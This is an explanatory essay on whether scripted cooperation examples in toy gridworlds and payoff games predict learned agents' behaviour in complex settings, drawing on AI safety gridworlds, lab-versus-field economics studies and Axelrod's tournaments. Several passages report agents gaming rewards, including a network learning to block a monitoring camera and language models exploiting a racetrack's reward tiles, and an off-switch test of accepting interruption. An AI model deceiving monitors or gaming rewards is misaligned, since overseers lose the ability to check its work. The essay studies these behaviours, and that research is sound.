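# Do hand-crafted examples of cooperation in toy environments predict how learned agents behave in complex ones?

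## Toy environments, scripted behaviour and learned behaviour

A toy environment is a small simulated world, such as a payoff table or a grid of cells, whose designer can list its rules and every possible outcome. Researchers in artificial intelligence use toy environments to study cooperation because a designer can set up situations where one action clearly helps another party and a different action clearly harms it. In such a hand-crafted example, the designer knows beforehand which action counts as helpful and which as harmful.

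The agents in these worlds follow either a scripted policy, which is a rule for acting that a person wrote, or a learned policy, which is one that training produced. Hand-crafted examples tend to come with a script, if only in the designer's head, in which the good agent walks to the switch and opens the door while the bad one stands in the corridor. A trained agent may do neither. Even if it does open the door in a grid of twenty cells, it may not do anything similar in a larger world among partners it has never met. The inference from script to trained agent can fail independently of the inference from small world to large one.

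### One small grid

*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) uses a grid that illustrates the basic terms. A wall with a door separates two agents, a leader on the left and a helper on the right. An apple lies on the helper's side, but only the leader can collect it. The door stays open while the helper stands on a particular switch cell, and the leader cannot work the switch. At every step, each agent stays where it is or moves one cell up, down, left or right. Two agents cannot share a cell.

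A state is a full description of this world at one moment: where each agent stands, whether the door is open, whether the apple is still there. The two agents' simultaneous moves form a joint action. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the joint action. A reward function then gives each player a number. Here the leader gets 1 for the apple, and the helper gets nothing from the world. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines a Markov game by its players, states, actions, transitions, a reward for each player, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and actions, not on anything earlier.

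The game is small enough to write out in full. If the grid has twenty free cells, there are 20 × 19 ways to place the two agents, and the apple is either present or gone, so there are at most 760 states. The door adds none, because the helper's position determines whether it is open. With 25 joint actions in each state, a table of 19,000 lines would describe the whole game, whereas a table for a warehouse would be too large to write.

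A policy maps what an agent observes to a probability for each action it could take. Its value is the expected sum of discounted rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, so that with γ = 0.9 an apple ten steps away is worth about 0.35 now. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy of high value by trial and error. In Q-learning, one common method, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted reward that follows from taking action a in state s, and after each step it revises the estimate:

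Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in that state, and α is the learning rate. Suppose all estimates begin at zero, α is 0.5, γ is 0.9 and the episode (one run of the world from start to finish) ends when the leader eats the apple. The first time the leader steps onto the apple, its estimate for that step rises to 0.5, and the second time to 0.75. The step before that earns no reward, but the next time the leader takes it, its estimate rises by 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.34. Value spreads backwards from the apple until the leader has a route that nobody scripted.

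Q-learning provably converges to the optimal value estimates in a finite environment with fixed rules, under certain conditions on the learning rate. This guarantee no longer holds when a second agent is also learning. Du and colleagues explain that each agent then faces a changing environment, because that environment includes the other agent, whose policy keeps changing.

### Social dilemmas

In the door grid, the helper loses nothing by standing on the switch and would gain nothing by standing elsewhere. Much of the interest in cooperation is in cases where the helper has to give something up. The standard tool for studying these cases is the payoff matrix, a table of each player's reward for every combination of choices.

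Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, set out the usual notation. Two players each cooperate or defect. R is the reward each gets when both cooperate, and P the punishment each gets when both defect. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. The game is a social dilemma when four conditions hold:

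1. R > P, so that both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
2. R > S, so that a player prefers mutual cooperation to being the sucker.
3. 2R > T + S, so that steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. T > R (greed) or P > S (fear), or both.

The Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 meets all of these conditions. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

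| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Row defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns one point more than cooperating whatever the other player does: 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Two players who both reason this way end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. They may defect out of greed, to gain from betraying a cooperator, or out of fear of being the only one to cooperate. In the Stag Hunt (R = 4, T = 3, P = 1, S = 0), only fear is a reason to defect, since a lone cooperator gets nothing but nobody gains by betraying a cooperator. Chicken (T = 4, R = 3, S = 1, P = 0) removes the fear and leaves the greed, because mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players.

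Formally, a payoff matrix is a Markov game with a single state, in which "cooperate" is one of two actions. This is a bigger simplification than it looks, because in the door grid no single move counts as helping. A step upwards helps only if the agent goes on to reach the switch and stays there. Leibo and colleagues argue more generally that cooperativeness is a property of policies, not of elementary actions. They propose sequential social dilemmas, in which cooperating or defecting takes many steps and has to be learned.

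### Building an example of help and an example of harm

A designer can construct help by giving one agent the means to do something that another agent cannot do for itself. The door and its switch are a clear example. To construct harm, Franzmeyer and colleagues kept the grid, left the door permanently open and moved the apple to the end of a dead-end passage. The leader can now reach the apple without help, but a helper standing at the entrance to the passage shuts the leader out completely.

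The designers settled a good deal before any training began. They settled the options: five moves, one switch, and no way for the leader to prop the door open or ask for help. They settled the labels too, since success is binary and the leader either gets the apple or does not, which leaves no room for half-helpful behaviour or for help that the leader would rather not have had. The partner was also their choice. They trained the leader first, alongside a helper that moved at random, and then froze its policy, so the helper deals with a partner that never adapts and never retaliates. Finally they set the horizon. The helper's reward in training was a measure of the leader's *choice*, meaning roughly how many different future states the leader could reach, and the designers decided whether that measure looked 1, 3 or 12 steps ahead. (Whether the trained helper opened the door or blocked the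 corridor turned out to depend partly on this setting.)

Other designers record the labels as a second score. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) gave each grid a visible reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden performance function, which measures what the designers want. In one grid, a movable box stands between the agent and its goal. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays stuck, and the hidden function deducts 10 points for that. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the grid, gives the resulting scores: 45 visible and 35 hidden for the direct route, and 43 on both for a detour that pushes the box sideways. The scores of a careful agent and a careless one therefore differ only because of two extra steps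 and a penalty that the designers chose. Leike and colleagues warn that each performance function fits its own grid and may not apply to other instances of the same problem.

### Three uses of a toy example

The simplest use of a toy environment is to illustrate an idea. Leike and colleagues say they want examples "to increase the concreteness of the discussion around AI safety", and a grid can do that without a trained agent, though a drawing would often work as well.

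A toy example can also prove that some behaviour is possible. *AI Risk Demos*, an essay on the website gwern.net, discusses a grid world that Stuart Armstrong proposed in September 2015. An agent earns reward by pushing blocks into a hole, while a camera watches the bottom row and ends the episode once one block has gone in. The agent does better if it first parks a block in front of the camera and then pushes in several others. A deep Q-network, which is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table, learned to do this after perhaps 100,000 trials. One such run is enough to show that a learner with no model of its world and no malice can deceive a monitor, but not how often other learners would do so.

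The same essay suggests that if the learner were replaced with a planner that simulates many sequences of moves before making one, the planner might usually find an acceptable strategy with 1,000 rounds of search but usually find the bad one with 10,000. These figures are conjectural, but if they are even roughly right, a test on a weak agent would be a misleading guide to a stronger one, even in the same grid.

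Forecasting is a more ambitious use of toy environments. Leike and colleagues propose that simple grids could act as "minimal safety checks", because an algorithm that behaves unsafely in a tiny world is unlikely to behave safely in a complicated one. By this argument, failure in a grid counts against an algorithm, but success doesn't show that it will behave well elsewhere. Claims about cooperation usually rely on success, inferring that an agent that helped in a toy environment will also help in a complex one. Failures can also be weak evidence. Leike and colleagues trained two deep reinforcement learning algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow, and in four of the grids both learned to collect high visible reward while scoring badly on the hidden function. They call this "to be expected", since neither algorithm had any way to take account of a score it never received. A result that is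 predictable from the set-up is a good illustration, but it adds little evidence about how agents will behave elsewhere.

A toy example of cooperation may illustrate helpfulness perfectly, and prove that a trained agent can be helpful, and still be no use for predicting how learned agents will behave in complex environments.

### Whether running a simple grid teaches anything

Ram Rachum and Charlie Steiner disagree about whether it is worth putting agents into such grids at all. In *All of Ram Rachum's Comments + Replies*, a page of exchanges from the forum LessWrong, Rachum says that much of the appeal of a demonstration is that it makes a safety problem relatable to people outside the field. Steiner replied that "surprises are very rare" in a simple gridworld, so anyone can work out the result by thinking, and describing the grid is enough to show someone the off-switch problem (whether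 an agent will stop people from turning it off).

Steiner also offered a test of whether a toy model is rich enough. People are often assumed to be Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose better actions with higher probability, but not always. Steiner argued that a toy model that does not quickly break this assumption is probably too simple to reveal anything interesting about more complicated models of people. The door grid does poorly on this test, because Franzmeyer and colleagues assume this kind of rationality in their leader. However, Steiner objected to grids with a simple right policy, not to all grids, and he allowed that an elaborate three-dimensional world can have the same defect.

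The argument for simple environments is that they make failures easier to interpret. In a complex environment, an agent that does not open the door may have failed to recognise it, failed to plan a route to the switch, or learned an objective that gives no weight to the leader's success. These failures look the same to an observer, but only the last concerns the agent's aims. Leike and colleagues therefore consider the simplicity of their grids an advantage, because it limits confounding factors. In *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, Pihlakas (2025) makes the same argument for a suite of grids about shared resources, and recommends that experimenters begin with minimal complexity and increase it later. He nevertheless considers the original grids arguably oversimplified. Their maps never changed, whereas his agents train on one set of layouts and are tested on another.

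The two camps disagree less than they seem to, and their remaining disagreement is partly about a factual question, whether simple grids produce surprises when somebody runs them. Sometimes they do. In one of the 2017 grids, an adversary guesses which of two boxes the agent will open and puts the reward in the other, so the right policy is to choose at random. Rainbow instead learned to walk into a wall and let the random moves added during training carry it to one box or the other. This worked reasonably well until the training schedule reduced the randomness. Probably few people would have predicted this behaviour from a description of the grid.

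In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the 2017 grids to text and placed four language models in them without telling the models the goals. One grid is a racetrack where the agent earns reward for stepping on arrow tiles, but the designers want it to complete laps. GPT-5-mini ended up repeatedly stepping on and off a single tile. Such behaviour does not necessarily reflect bad aims, because much of another model's failure on the racetrack came from not knowing the task. Qwen3-235B-Instruct had a hidden score of −9.06, which rose to 21.96 when the experimenters told it to complete laps. The instruction did not fix the whole failure, since a sibling model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, reached 48.42 without it.

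That sibling also had the best hidden score of the four models, 41.27, in the off-switch grid. In this grid, an agent must cross a tile on its way to the goal, and the tile may freeze it unless it first presses a button that disables the interruption. A high score is supposed to indicate that the agent accepts interruption. Çağatan and Zhao inspected the model's behaviour and found that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to collect. It walked straight onto the tile, and when the grid froze, it inferred that the item "must have been picked up". This counts against Steiner's view, at least for agents that interpret a grid instead of learning it from scratch. It doesn't support the defenders of simplicity either, because even in a world of a few dozen cells, a misreading looked like acceptance of interruption in the score.

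## What it would take for a toy example to predict

The off-switch grid shows that an agent's score can be a misleading measure of its behavior even in the environment where it earned that score. Forecasting from a toy example is harder still, because both the agent and its environment may be different in the case that matters.

### Two gaps

With the door grid as the starting point, there are four cases to keep apart.

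| | Simple setting | Complex setting |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted behaviour | A written rule sends the helper to the switch in a grid of twenty cells | The same written rule runs in a warehouse with many doors, people and errands |
| Learned behaviour | A trained helper acts in the twenty-cell grid | A trained helper acts in the warehouse |

Hand-crafted examples belong in the top left cell, and claims about how trained agents will behave in the world belong in the bottom right. Inferring one from the other takes two steps, from scripted to learned behaviour and from a simple setting to a complex one, and a study usually tests only one of them. Researchers who train a helper in a small grid and check whether it opens the door move down the left-hand column. They find out whether training produces the behaviour the designer had in mind, but only in a simple setting. Researchers who take a trained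 agent and enlarge its world move along the bottom row, and don't learn whether the designer's script described the agent well.

Even if a script works in the warehouse and training reproduces the script's behaviour in the grid, we still have no evidence about how the trained helper would behave in the warehouse. A written rule such as "find the switch for the door that blocks the other agent, and stand on it" might work in any building with switches. But an agent trained in the small grid may have learned only to "walk to the third cell of the second row", which looks the same in that grid and is useless anywhere else.

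### Four grades of prediction

"Predict" can mean several things of very different strength. The grades below run from the strongest claim to the weakest.

| What carries over | Data that would confirm it | Data that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The rate of a behaviour | Agents that help in 80% of toy episodes help in about 80% of complex ones, within a margin that the researchers fixed beforehand | Rates that differ by more than the margin |
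| The ranking of agents or methods | Agents that help more than others in the toy environment also do so in the complex one | No relation between the two orderings, in a sample large enough to reveal a useful one |
| The direction of an effect | A change that increases helping in the toy environment, such as a longer look-ahead, also increases it in the complex one | The same change makes no difference there, or reduces helping |
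| Only the possibility of the behaviour | One clear case in the complex setting | Strictly nothing, although a long and varied search without a single case makes the claim less plausible |

A toy example can predict how agents rank without predicting their rates. If every agent helped half as often in the warehouse as in the grid, the grid would give the right ranking but the wrong rates. A ranking, or even the direction of an effect, can be enough for someone choosing between two training methods. But someone deciding whether to put a particular agent into a warehouse needs something close to a rate, since the most helpful of forty agents may still not be helpful enough.

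Even the weakest grade of prediction needs some evidence from the complex setting. We know that blocking a camera with a box is possible in the grid because a network learned to do it there. That doesn't show it is possible in a world with several cameras and a human guard, but it is a reason to look.

### Forty agents are forty observations

Rankings are the grade of prediction that researchers most often check with statistics, and the result is easy to overstate. In an invented example, a laboratory gives each of forty trained agents one helpfulness score in a toy grid, then tests every agent in 85 complex conditions, which yields 3,400 rows of data. The toy and complex scores correlate at 0.30, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. For simplicity, assume that each agent behaves almost identically in all 85 conditions, so the correlation is 0.30 whether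 the analyst uses the forty agents' averages or every row.

The usual way to put a margin of error on a correlation r is Fisher's transformation:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], with standard error 1/√(n − 3)

For r = 0.30, z is 0.310. If n is 40, the standard error is 0.164, and the 95% interval for z (1.96 standard errors either side) runs from −0.013 to 0.632, or about −0.01 to 0.56 as a correlation. That interval includes zero, so the toy score may be worthless as a predictor. If n is 3,400, the standard error falls to 0.017 and the interval for the correlation narrows to about 0.27 to 0.33, which appears to establish a modest but definite relation.

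The first analysis is the right one for a claim about how a new agent would behave. The data contain only forty toy scores, each repeated 85 times beside nearly identical results, but Fisher's formula assumes that the rows are independent. If one unusually selfish agent happened to do badly in the grid, the second analysis would count that accident 85 times. Another 85 conditions would narrow the second interval again without adding evidence about other agents, whereas another forty agents would narrow the first interval to about 0.09 to 0.49 if the correlation stayed the same. Extra conditions do help when behaviour varies between them, because they make each agent's average more accurate. Forty agents is a realistic sample, since one study of language-model teams compared 41 models, but the effective number may be smaller if several agents are slight variants of one model.

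Prediction on held-out agents is a stronger test. The analyst works out a rule from thirty agents, uses it to predict how the other ten will score in the complex environment, and only then looks at their actual scores. This guards against picking a toy score that correlates with complex behaviour by chance. An analyst who tries twenty independent toy scores, none of them related to complex behaviour, has about a 64% chance of finding at least one correlation that is significant at the 5% level, but that score will probably fail on the held-out agents. If the forecast is meant to cover a new training method, the analyst should hold out every agent from one method, since otherwise agents trained by the same method will be in both groups.

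Held-out predictions must also be compared with simply guessing the average. At a correlation of 0.30, knowing the toy score reduces the typical prediction error by less than 5%, because √(1 − 0.30²) is 0.954. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, choosing the more helpful of two agents by their toy scores would be right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### Whether people who share in the laboratory share outside it

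Experimental economists have studied for about two decades whether people's behaviour in toy environments, in this case small games for money, predicts their behaviour in more complex settings. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other gets the rest. In the ultimatum game, the second player can refuse the offer, and then neither gets anything. In the trust game, one player sends money, the experimenter multiplies it, and the other player decides how much to return. In a public goods game, several players pay into a common pot, which the experimenter enlarges and shares out equally. Because the same people can play the games and then face real requests for help, this research isolates the effect of moving from a simple setting to a complex one, but it doesn't test whether scripted behaviour predicts learned behaviour.

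Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, argued that behavior in these games depends not only on money but also on moral considerations, scrutiny by others, the context of the decision, the size of the stakes, and the kind of person who volunteers. Their most telling example is List's experiment with sports-card dealers. In the laboratory, dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more, although nothing obliged them to. List then sent buyers to dealers at a card show, where the dealers did not know they were being recorded. When buyers could not have a card graded, or were unlikely to come back, price had little relation to quality. The strong laboratory effect had largely disappeared, so the laboratory result failed to predict the direction of the effect, not only its rate.

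In a donation experiment by Benz and Meier, which Levitt and List also describe, people's generosity in the laboratory correlated to some extent with their generosity outside it. Yet people who had never given to the charities in question gave them 60% of their laboratory money, so a forecaster who used that rate to predict their giving outside the laboratory would have been badly wrong.

These studies each pair one game with one or two situations, so their results could reflect chance or selective reporting. In *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015) tried to be more systematic. They brought 363 people to a London laboratory on three days of one week. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their past good deeds on the first day, and played seven games, once each, with anonymous partners on the second. On the third, they did an unrelated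 task and collected £30 in notes and coins. As they left, a research assistant asked them for help with two bulky boxes, the loan of a phone, or money for a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory, depending on the session.

Only one of 48 correlations between a game decision and a field behaviour was significant at the 5% level, though chance alone would produce two or three. It was a correlation of 0.54 between the amount people sent in the trust game and their gifts to the children's charity, and Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez regard it as probably spurious. The games did little better with past behaviour, where no correlation with the questionnaire exceeded 0.2. Decisions in different games did predict one another, with 32 of 48 correlations significant and six above 0.4. This is a warning for anyone who validates one grid world against another, because toy environments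 can agree with each other and still have no visible relation to anything outside them.

The study was too small to show that the relation is zero. Between 44 and 73 people faced each situation, and only half of them had played certain roles in the games. With fifty people, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant, so the study would usually miss a true correlation of 0.14. Carrying the boxes was also a poor test, because 88% of people agreed to do it, which left little variation to predict. But even among the 180 people who faced the three requests for money, no game decision correlated significantly with donations.

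The journal version, *On the external validity of social preference games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez, 2019), counts 40 correlations between behaviour in the games and in the field. The only significant one is no longer significant after correction for the number of tests, according to the London School of Economics summary *Learning about pro social behaviours out of the lab*. The journal version also adds a meta-analysis of earlier work, in which 39.7% of the reported correlations were significant and the average was 0.14. Assuming bell-shaped scores, as before, a game with that correlation would identify the more generous of two people about 54% of the time. The true average may be lower, since researchers are more likely to submit and publish positive findings.

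An average over many pairs of games and situations can hide pairs that match well. In *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023) tested whether a game is more predictive the more closely it resembles its target situation. The target was a request from a woman with a charity bucket, whom participants met in a university square a few days after the game. About a hundred people completed the experiment with each game, and the same group played the first two. The correlations for the second and third games can be calculated from the reported differences.

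| Game | Recipient | Source of the money | How people gave | Correlation with giving in the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Another participant | Experimenter | By computer | 0.21 |
| 2 | A charity | Experimenter | By computer | about 0.18 |
| 3 | A charity | Earned in a typing task | By computer | about 0.58 |
| 4 | A charity | Earned in a typing task | To a woman with a bucket | 0.65 |

A correlation of 0.65 is high for two pieces of human behaviour on different days. At that level, the game would correctly identify the more generous of two people about 72% of the time. But by the fourth version, the game nearly matches the situation it forecasts, down to the wording of the request. The added realism did not improve the forecast of who would follow up an email about volunteering sent some weeks later, so the game did not become a better measure of kindness in general. This fits List's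 claim about laboratory games that a representative environment matters more for generalisation than a representative sample of people.

If a toy environment predicts only what it resembles, its designer has to say in advance what it should resemble. *Searching for the external validity of social preference games* (Navarro-Martinez and Pirla, 2025) notes that economists seldom have guidance on this. When a game fails to predict some behaviour, its users can say they never meant it to, and when it succeeds, they can find an analogy to explain why. The paper reviews 52 papers in leading economics journals and finds that 34 named at least one real setting to which the games should relate. They mentioned 46 settings, from tipping to household bargaining. A designer who doesn't state the intended setting of a grid world can likewise take credit for its successful predictions and dismiss its failures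 as irrelevant.

### The defence of laboratory games

Kessler and Vesterlund (2015), in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, reply that critics hold the games to a standard that most experiments never aimed at. Few economists expect the size of a laboratory effect to recur elsewhere, but they do expect its direction to. To make this precise, Kessler and Vesterlund borrow a framework in which an outcome depends on everything that could cause it:

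Y = f(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ)

An experiment varies X₁ and holds the other causes fixed. For the size of the effect to carry over, the contribution of X₁ must be separable from that of the other causes, and Y must be linear in X₁. The direction of the effect carries over under much weaker conditions. Y must always rise, or always fall, as X₁ increases, and the other causes must not reverse the relation at the values they take outside the laboratory. This defence therefore claims only that the direction carries over. Levitt and List largely agree, since they too think qualitative findings are likely to generalise where magnitudes do not.

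Colin Camerer, another defender of laboratory experiments, goes further. According to Kessler and Vesterlund, he argues that an experiment designed to find general principles isn't meant to forecast any particular setting, so it doesn't matter whether it does. They disagree on this point because a general principle found in an experiment must also hold in other environments with similar characteristics. A principle drawn from a grid world must meet the same requirement.

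Armin Falk and James Heckman, who devised the framework, think many of the recent objections are misguided and want more laboratory experiments. Al-Ubaydli and List argue in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics* that nobody can draw strong empirical conclusions until researchers run more field experiments connecting the laboratory with the settings of interest.

Experiments predict the direction of an effect more reliably than its size, but Kessler and Vesterlund's own chapter describes two auction cases in which the direction reversed. They attribute the reversals to features that the first experiments left out, and say they know of no evidence that laboratory methods themselves, such as scrutiny and the use of volunteers, reverse an effect. That distinction matters for judging laboratories, but a forecaster relying on the first experiments would have predicted the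 wrong direction whatever the cause.

### The argument from mechanism

After such failures, it is natural to look for the cause of the behaviour. The same behaviour in a toy environment can have different causes, which may lead to different behaviour elsewhere, so observing it is not enough to predict what will happen in a new setting. Someone who knows the cause can ask whether it will also be present there. For example, a program that sorts a hundred short lists correctly may still fail on a long one, but a reader who understands why each step of the code brings a list closer to order can be confident that it will sort lists of any length.

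The argument is somewhat convincing for trained agents. An observer who knew that Rainbow's early score in the two-box grid depended on random training moves could have predicted its decline, which the score alone gave no reason to expect.

One of the auction reversals also supports the argument. In a Dutch auction the price falls until somebody accepts it, while in a sealed-bid auction everyone submits a single offer. Early laboratory studies found that sealed bids raised more money, and a later field study found the opposite. Katok and Kwasnica noticed that prices in the laboratory had fallen by between 0.75% and 2% of their maximum every second, and prices in the field by about 5% a day. When they varied the speed in the laboratory, sealed bids raised more money if the price fell quickly, and the Dutch auction raised more if it fell slowly. They suggest that a slow auction takes up bidders'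 time and attention, so bidders end it early by accepting a higher price. A forecaster who knows this can predict which format will raise more money in a new auction, at least if it resembles these in other respects.

The other reversal counts against the argument. In an all-pay charity auction, every bidder pays, including the losers. In theory this should raise more money than other methods, and in laboratory experiments it did. But in two field studies contributions fell, because many potential donors stayed away. The theory may well have been right about the people who bid. It assumed that everybody would take part, and the experiments were designed with the same assumption, so they could not test it. The door grid has a similar limitation, because its helper cannot leave.

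Levitt and List's own account of the laboratory is a further test, since they offer a mechanism and derive predictions from it. A person choosing action a gets a moral payoff M and a financial payoff W:

U(a, v, n, s) = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)

Here v is the size of the stakes, n the strength of the social norm and s the degree of scrutiny. The model predicts that people will behave better when others are watching and, typically, that they will be less generous as the stakes rise. The evidence on scrutiny mostly supports the model. In one dictator game, 46% of players gave at least $3 out of $10 under normal conditions, and 16% did so when the experimenter could not tell who had given what, although other experiments cast doubt on this result. The evidence on stakes is less clear. Raising the sum from $10 to $100 cut the median offer from 40% to 20% in one study, but another found no perceptible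 difference between $10 and $40. The model predicts the direction of these effects, correctly in some cases, but not their size.

Researchers can also reason plausibly about causes and still pick the wrong feature. Wang and Navarro-Martinez had good reason to think that a needy recipient would bring the dictator game closer to charitable giving. Making the recipient needy did not improve the correlation between the two, and most of the improvement came when people had earned the money.

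The comparison with a sorting program therefore makes toy examples look more predictive than they are. A sorting program operates only on lists, so a reader of its code can check that nothing else will interfere. A forecast about a warehouse needs both a correct account of why the agent helps and some assurance that nothing in the warehouse will override that reason, and studying the agent in the grid cannot provide that assurance. Understanding the mechanism is still more useful than a record of good behaviour, because it helps researchers decide which changes to test first. In both auction cases, though, researchers identified the missing factor only after the field results had contradicted the laboratory results.

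## Scripted and learned strategies in the same simple game

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, researchers can compare scripted and learned behaviour without changing the setting. Two players face the same payoff matrix every round, and each can base its next move on all previous moves. People have written strategies for this game for about fifty years, and researchers have since trained others, so the two kinds can play each other.

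### Axelrod's tournaments

The political scientist Robert Axelrod collected the best-known scripts in two computer tournaments, whose results he published in 1980. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself, and a program that cooperated at random half the time. The payoffs were T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and the highest average score won. Fourteen programs entered the first tournament, and Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit for tat, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move.

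The second tournament had 63 programs, and Axelrod concealed the length of the matches so that no program could plan to defect in the last round. Tit for tat won again, which was more surprising than its first win because the new entrants knew the fourteen earlier strategies. According to *Evolutionary games on graphs*, many of the new programs would have done substantially better than tit for tat in the first tournament.

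Tit for tat never defects first, so it never outscores its partner within a match. It won because it and its partners both scored well. Axelrod attributed its success to being nice (never the first to defect), ready to retaliate, forgiving, not envious of its partner's score, and simple.

In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025), Knight, Campbell and colleagues got the surviving Fortran programs running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63% of the repetitions. A more elaborate variant by Otto Borufsen won 31%, so a different random seed could easily have given Axelrod a different winner. The programs also cooperated unusually often, in 75% of moves on average, probably because many entrants had designed theirs to resemble tit for tat or to cooperate with it.

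Tit for tat is hard to beat in a field like that, and it usually still finished first when Knight and colleagues added up to four outside strategies. It does less well when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, and they take turns defecting until another accident occurs, so each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. When Knight and colleagues flipped 1% of moves at random, average cooperation fell to 65% and Borufsen's program, now tenth, finished above tit for tat. Even among scripted strategies, the ranking depends on which strategies compete and whether moves are sometimes flipped at random.

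### When tit for tat is stable

Suppose that after each round the game continues with probability w. Two tit-for-tat players always cooperate, and each can expect

R + wR + w²R + … = R/(1 − w)

To see whether one of them could gain by switching, note that tit for tat's next move depends only on its partner's last one. The partner is therefore always in one of two situations: tit for tat is about to cooperate, or it is about to defect. Some best reply makes the same choice every time a situation recurs, which leaves two alternatives to steady cooperation. The partner can always defect, earning T once and P ever after, or it can alternate between defecting and cooperating, earning T and S in turn. Steady cooperation does at least as well as constant defection if

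R/(1 − w) ≥ T + wP/(1 − w), which simplifies to w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

and at least as well as alternation if

R/(1 − w) ≥ (T + wS)/(1 − w²), which simplifies to w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S)

Tit for tat is stable against itself when w is at least the larger of these two fractions. For the Prisoner's Dilemma introduced earlier, with T = 4, both fractions equal one third. Axelrod used a higher temptation payoff, which makes the fractions one half and two thirds, so w must be at least two thirds. The announced rules of his second tournament implied a w of about 0.997.

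Stability here means only that neither player can gain by switching strategies alone. Always defecting is also stable against itself, whatever the value of w, because a player who cooperates against it gets S instead of P and never gets cooperation in return. The condition therefore shows that cooperation can last once it exists, but not which stable outcome two learners will reach.

### Why learners miss it

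A learner usually starts with a more or less random policy and shifts it towards whatever pays at the moment. In the matrix with T = 4, cooperating always costs a player one point, and a partner's cooperation is always worth three. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability p after the learner has cooperated and q after it has defected. Cooperating now costs one point and raises the chance of the partner's cooperation next round by p − q. With a discount factor γ, it pays only if

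γ(p − q) > 1/3

Against tit for tat, p − q is 1, which gives the same threshold as before. But an untrained partner's moves do not depend systematically on the learner's, so p and q are about equal. Cooperation then loses a point each time, and the learner drifts towards defection. The partner is also learning and drifts the same way. Once p and q are both near zero, the difference between them must be small, so cooperation does not become worthwhile later.

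Even a learner that met tit for tat would not necessarily become like it. It would learn to cooperate, but it would have no reason to learn to retaliate, since defecting against tit for tat only costs it points. Two learners that cooperate unconditionally soon give each other a reason to defect. (Real learners usually condition on both players' last moves, so this is a simplification, but the difficulty is the same.)

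Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested such learners in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. Each player received −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. When only one player defected, the defector received 0 and the cooperator −3. The discount factor, which corresponds to w, was 0.96, well above the 0.5 that tit for tat needs to be stable with these payoffs. Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Over 50 training runs, pairs of independent learners still averaged −1.98 a round, which is almost pure mutual defection.

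Foerster and colleagues describe this as consistent with Sandholm and Crites's 1996 study of independent Q-learners in the same game. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2023) also reports scores of −2.0 each for pairs of independent learners, using a more recent training algorithm and a finite number of rounds.

### Taking the partner's learning into account

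Independent learners treat the partner as a fixed part of the world. Foerster and colleagues changed this with a learning rule called LOLA, in which an agent looks one step ahead at how its partner will learn. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two agents' policy parameters and V₁ and V₂ their expected returns. The rule then works as follows:

1. The agent predicts its partner's next learning step, Δθ₂ = η ∂V₂/∂θ₂, where η is the size of the step.
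2. It estimates its own return after that step, which is roughly V₁ + Δθ₂ · ∂V₁/∂θ₂.
3. Since Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, the agent adjusts its own policy partly to change what its partner will learn.

With a step size of δ, the resulting change in θ₁ is

δ ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + δη (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

The first term is the update an independent learner would make. The second multiplies how much the agent gains when its partner's policy changes by how much the agent's own policy alters the partner's incentive to change. By answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, the agent widens the gap between p and q, and its partner then learns that cooperating earns more reward. Unlike an independent learner, a LOLA agent takes this effect on its partner's next update into account, which makes retaliation worth learning.

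| Pair of learners | Average return per round | Classified as tit for tat |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, exact gradients | −1.98 | 20.8% |
| LOLA, exact gradients | −1.06 | 81.0% |
| Independent, gradients estimated from play | −1.98 | 20.0% |
| LOLA, gradients estimated from play | −1.17 | 66.4% |

The returns are safer to rely on than the percentages. If a fifth of the independent pairs had really sustained cooperation, their average return would have been about −1.8. Still, the two learning rules produced very different results, and the LOLA pairs mostly learned the strategy that Rapoport had written by hand.

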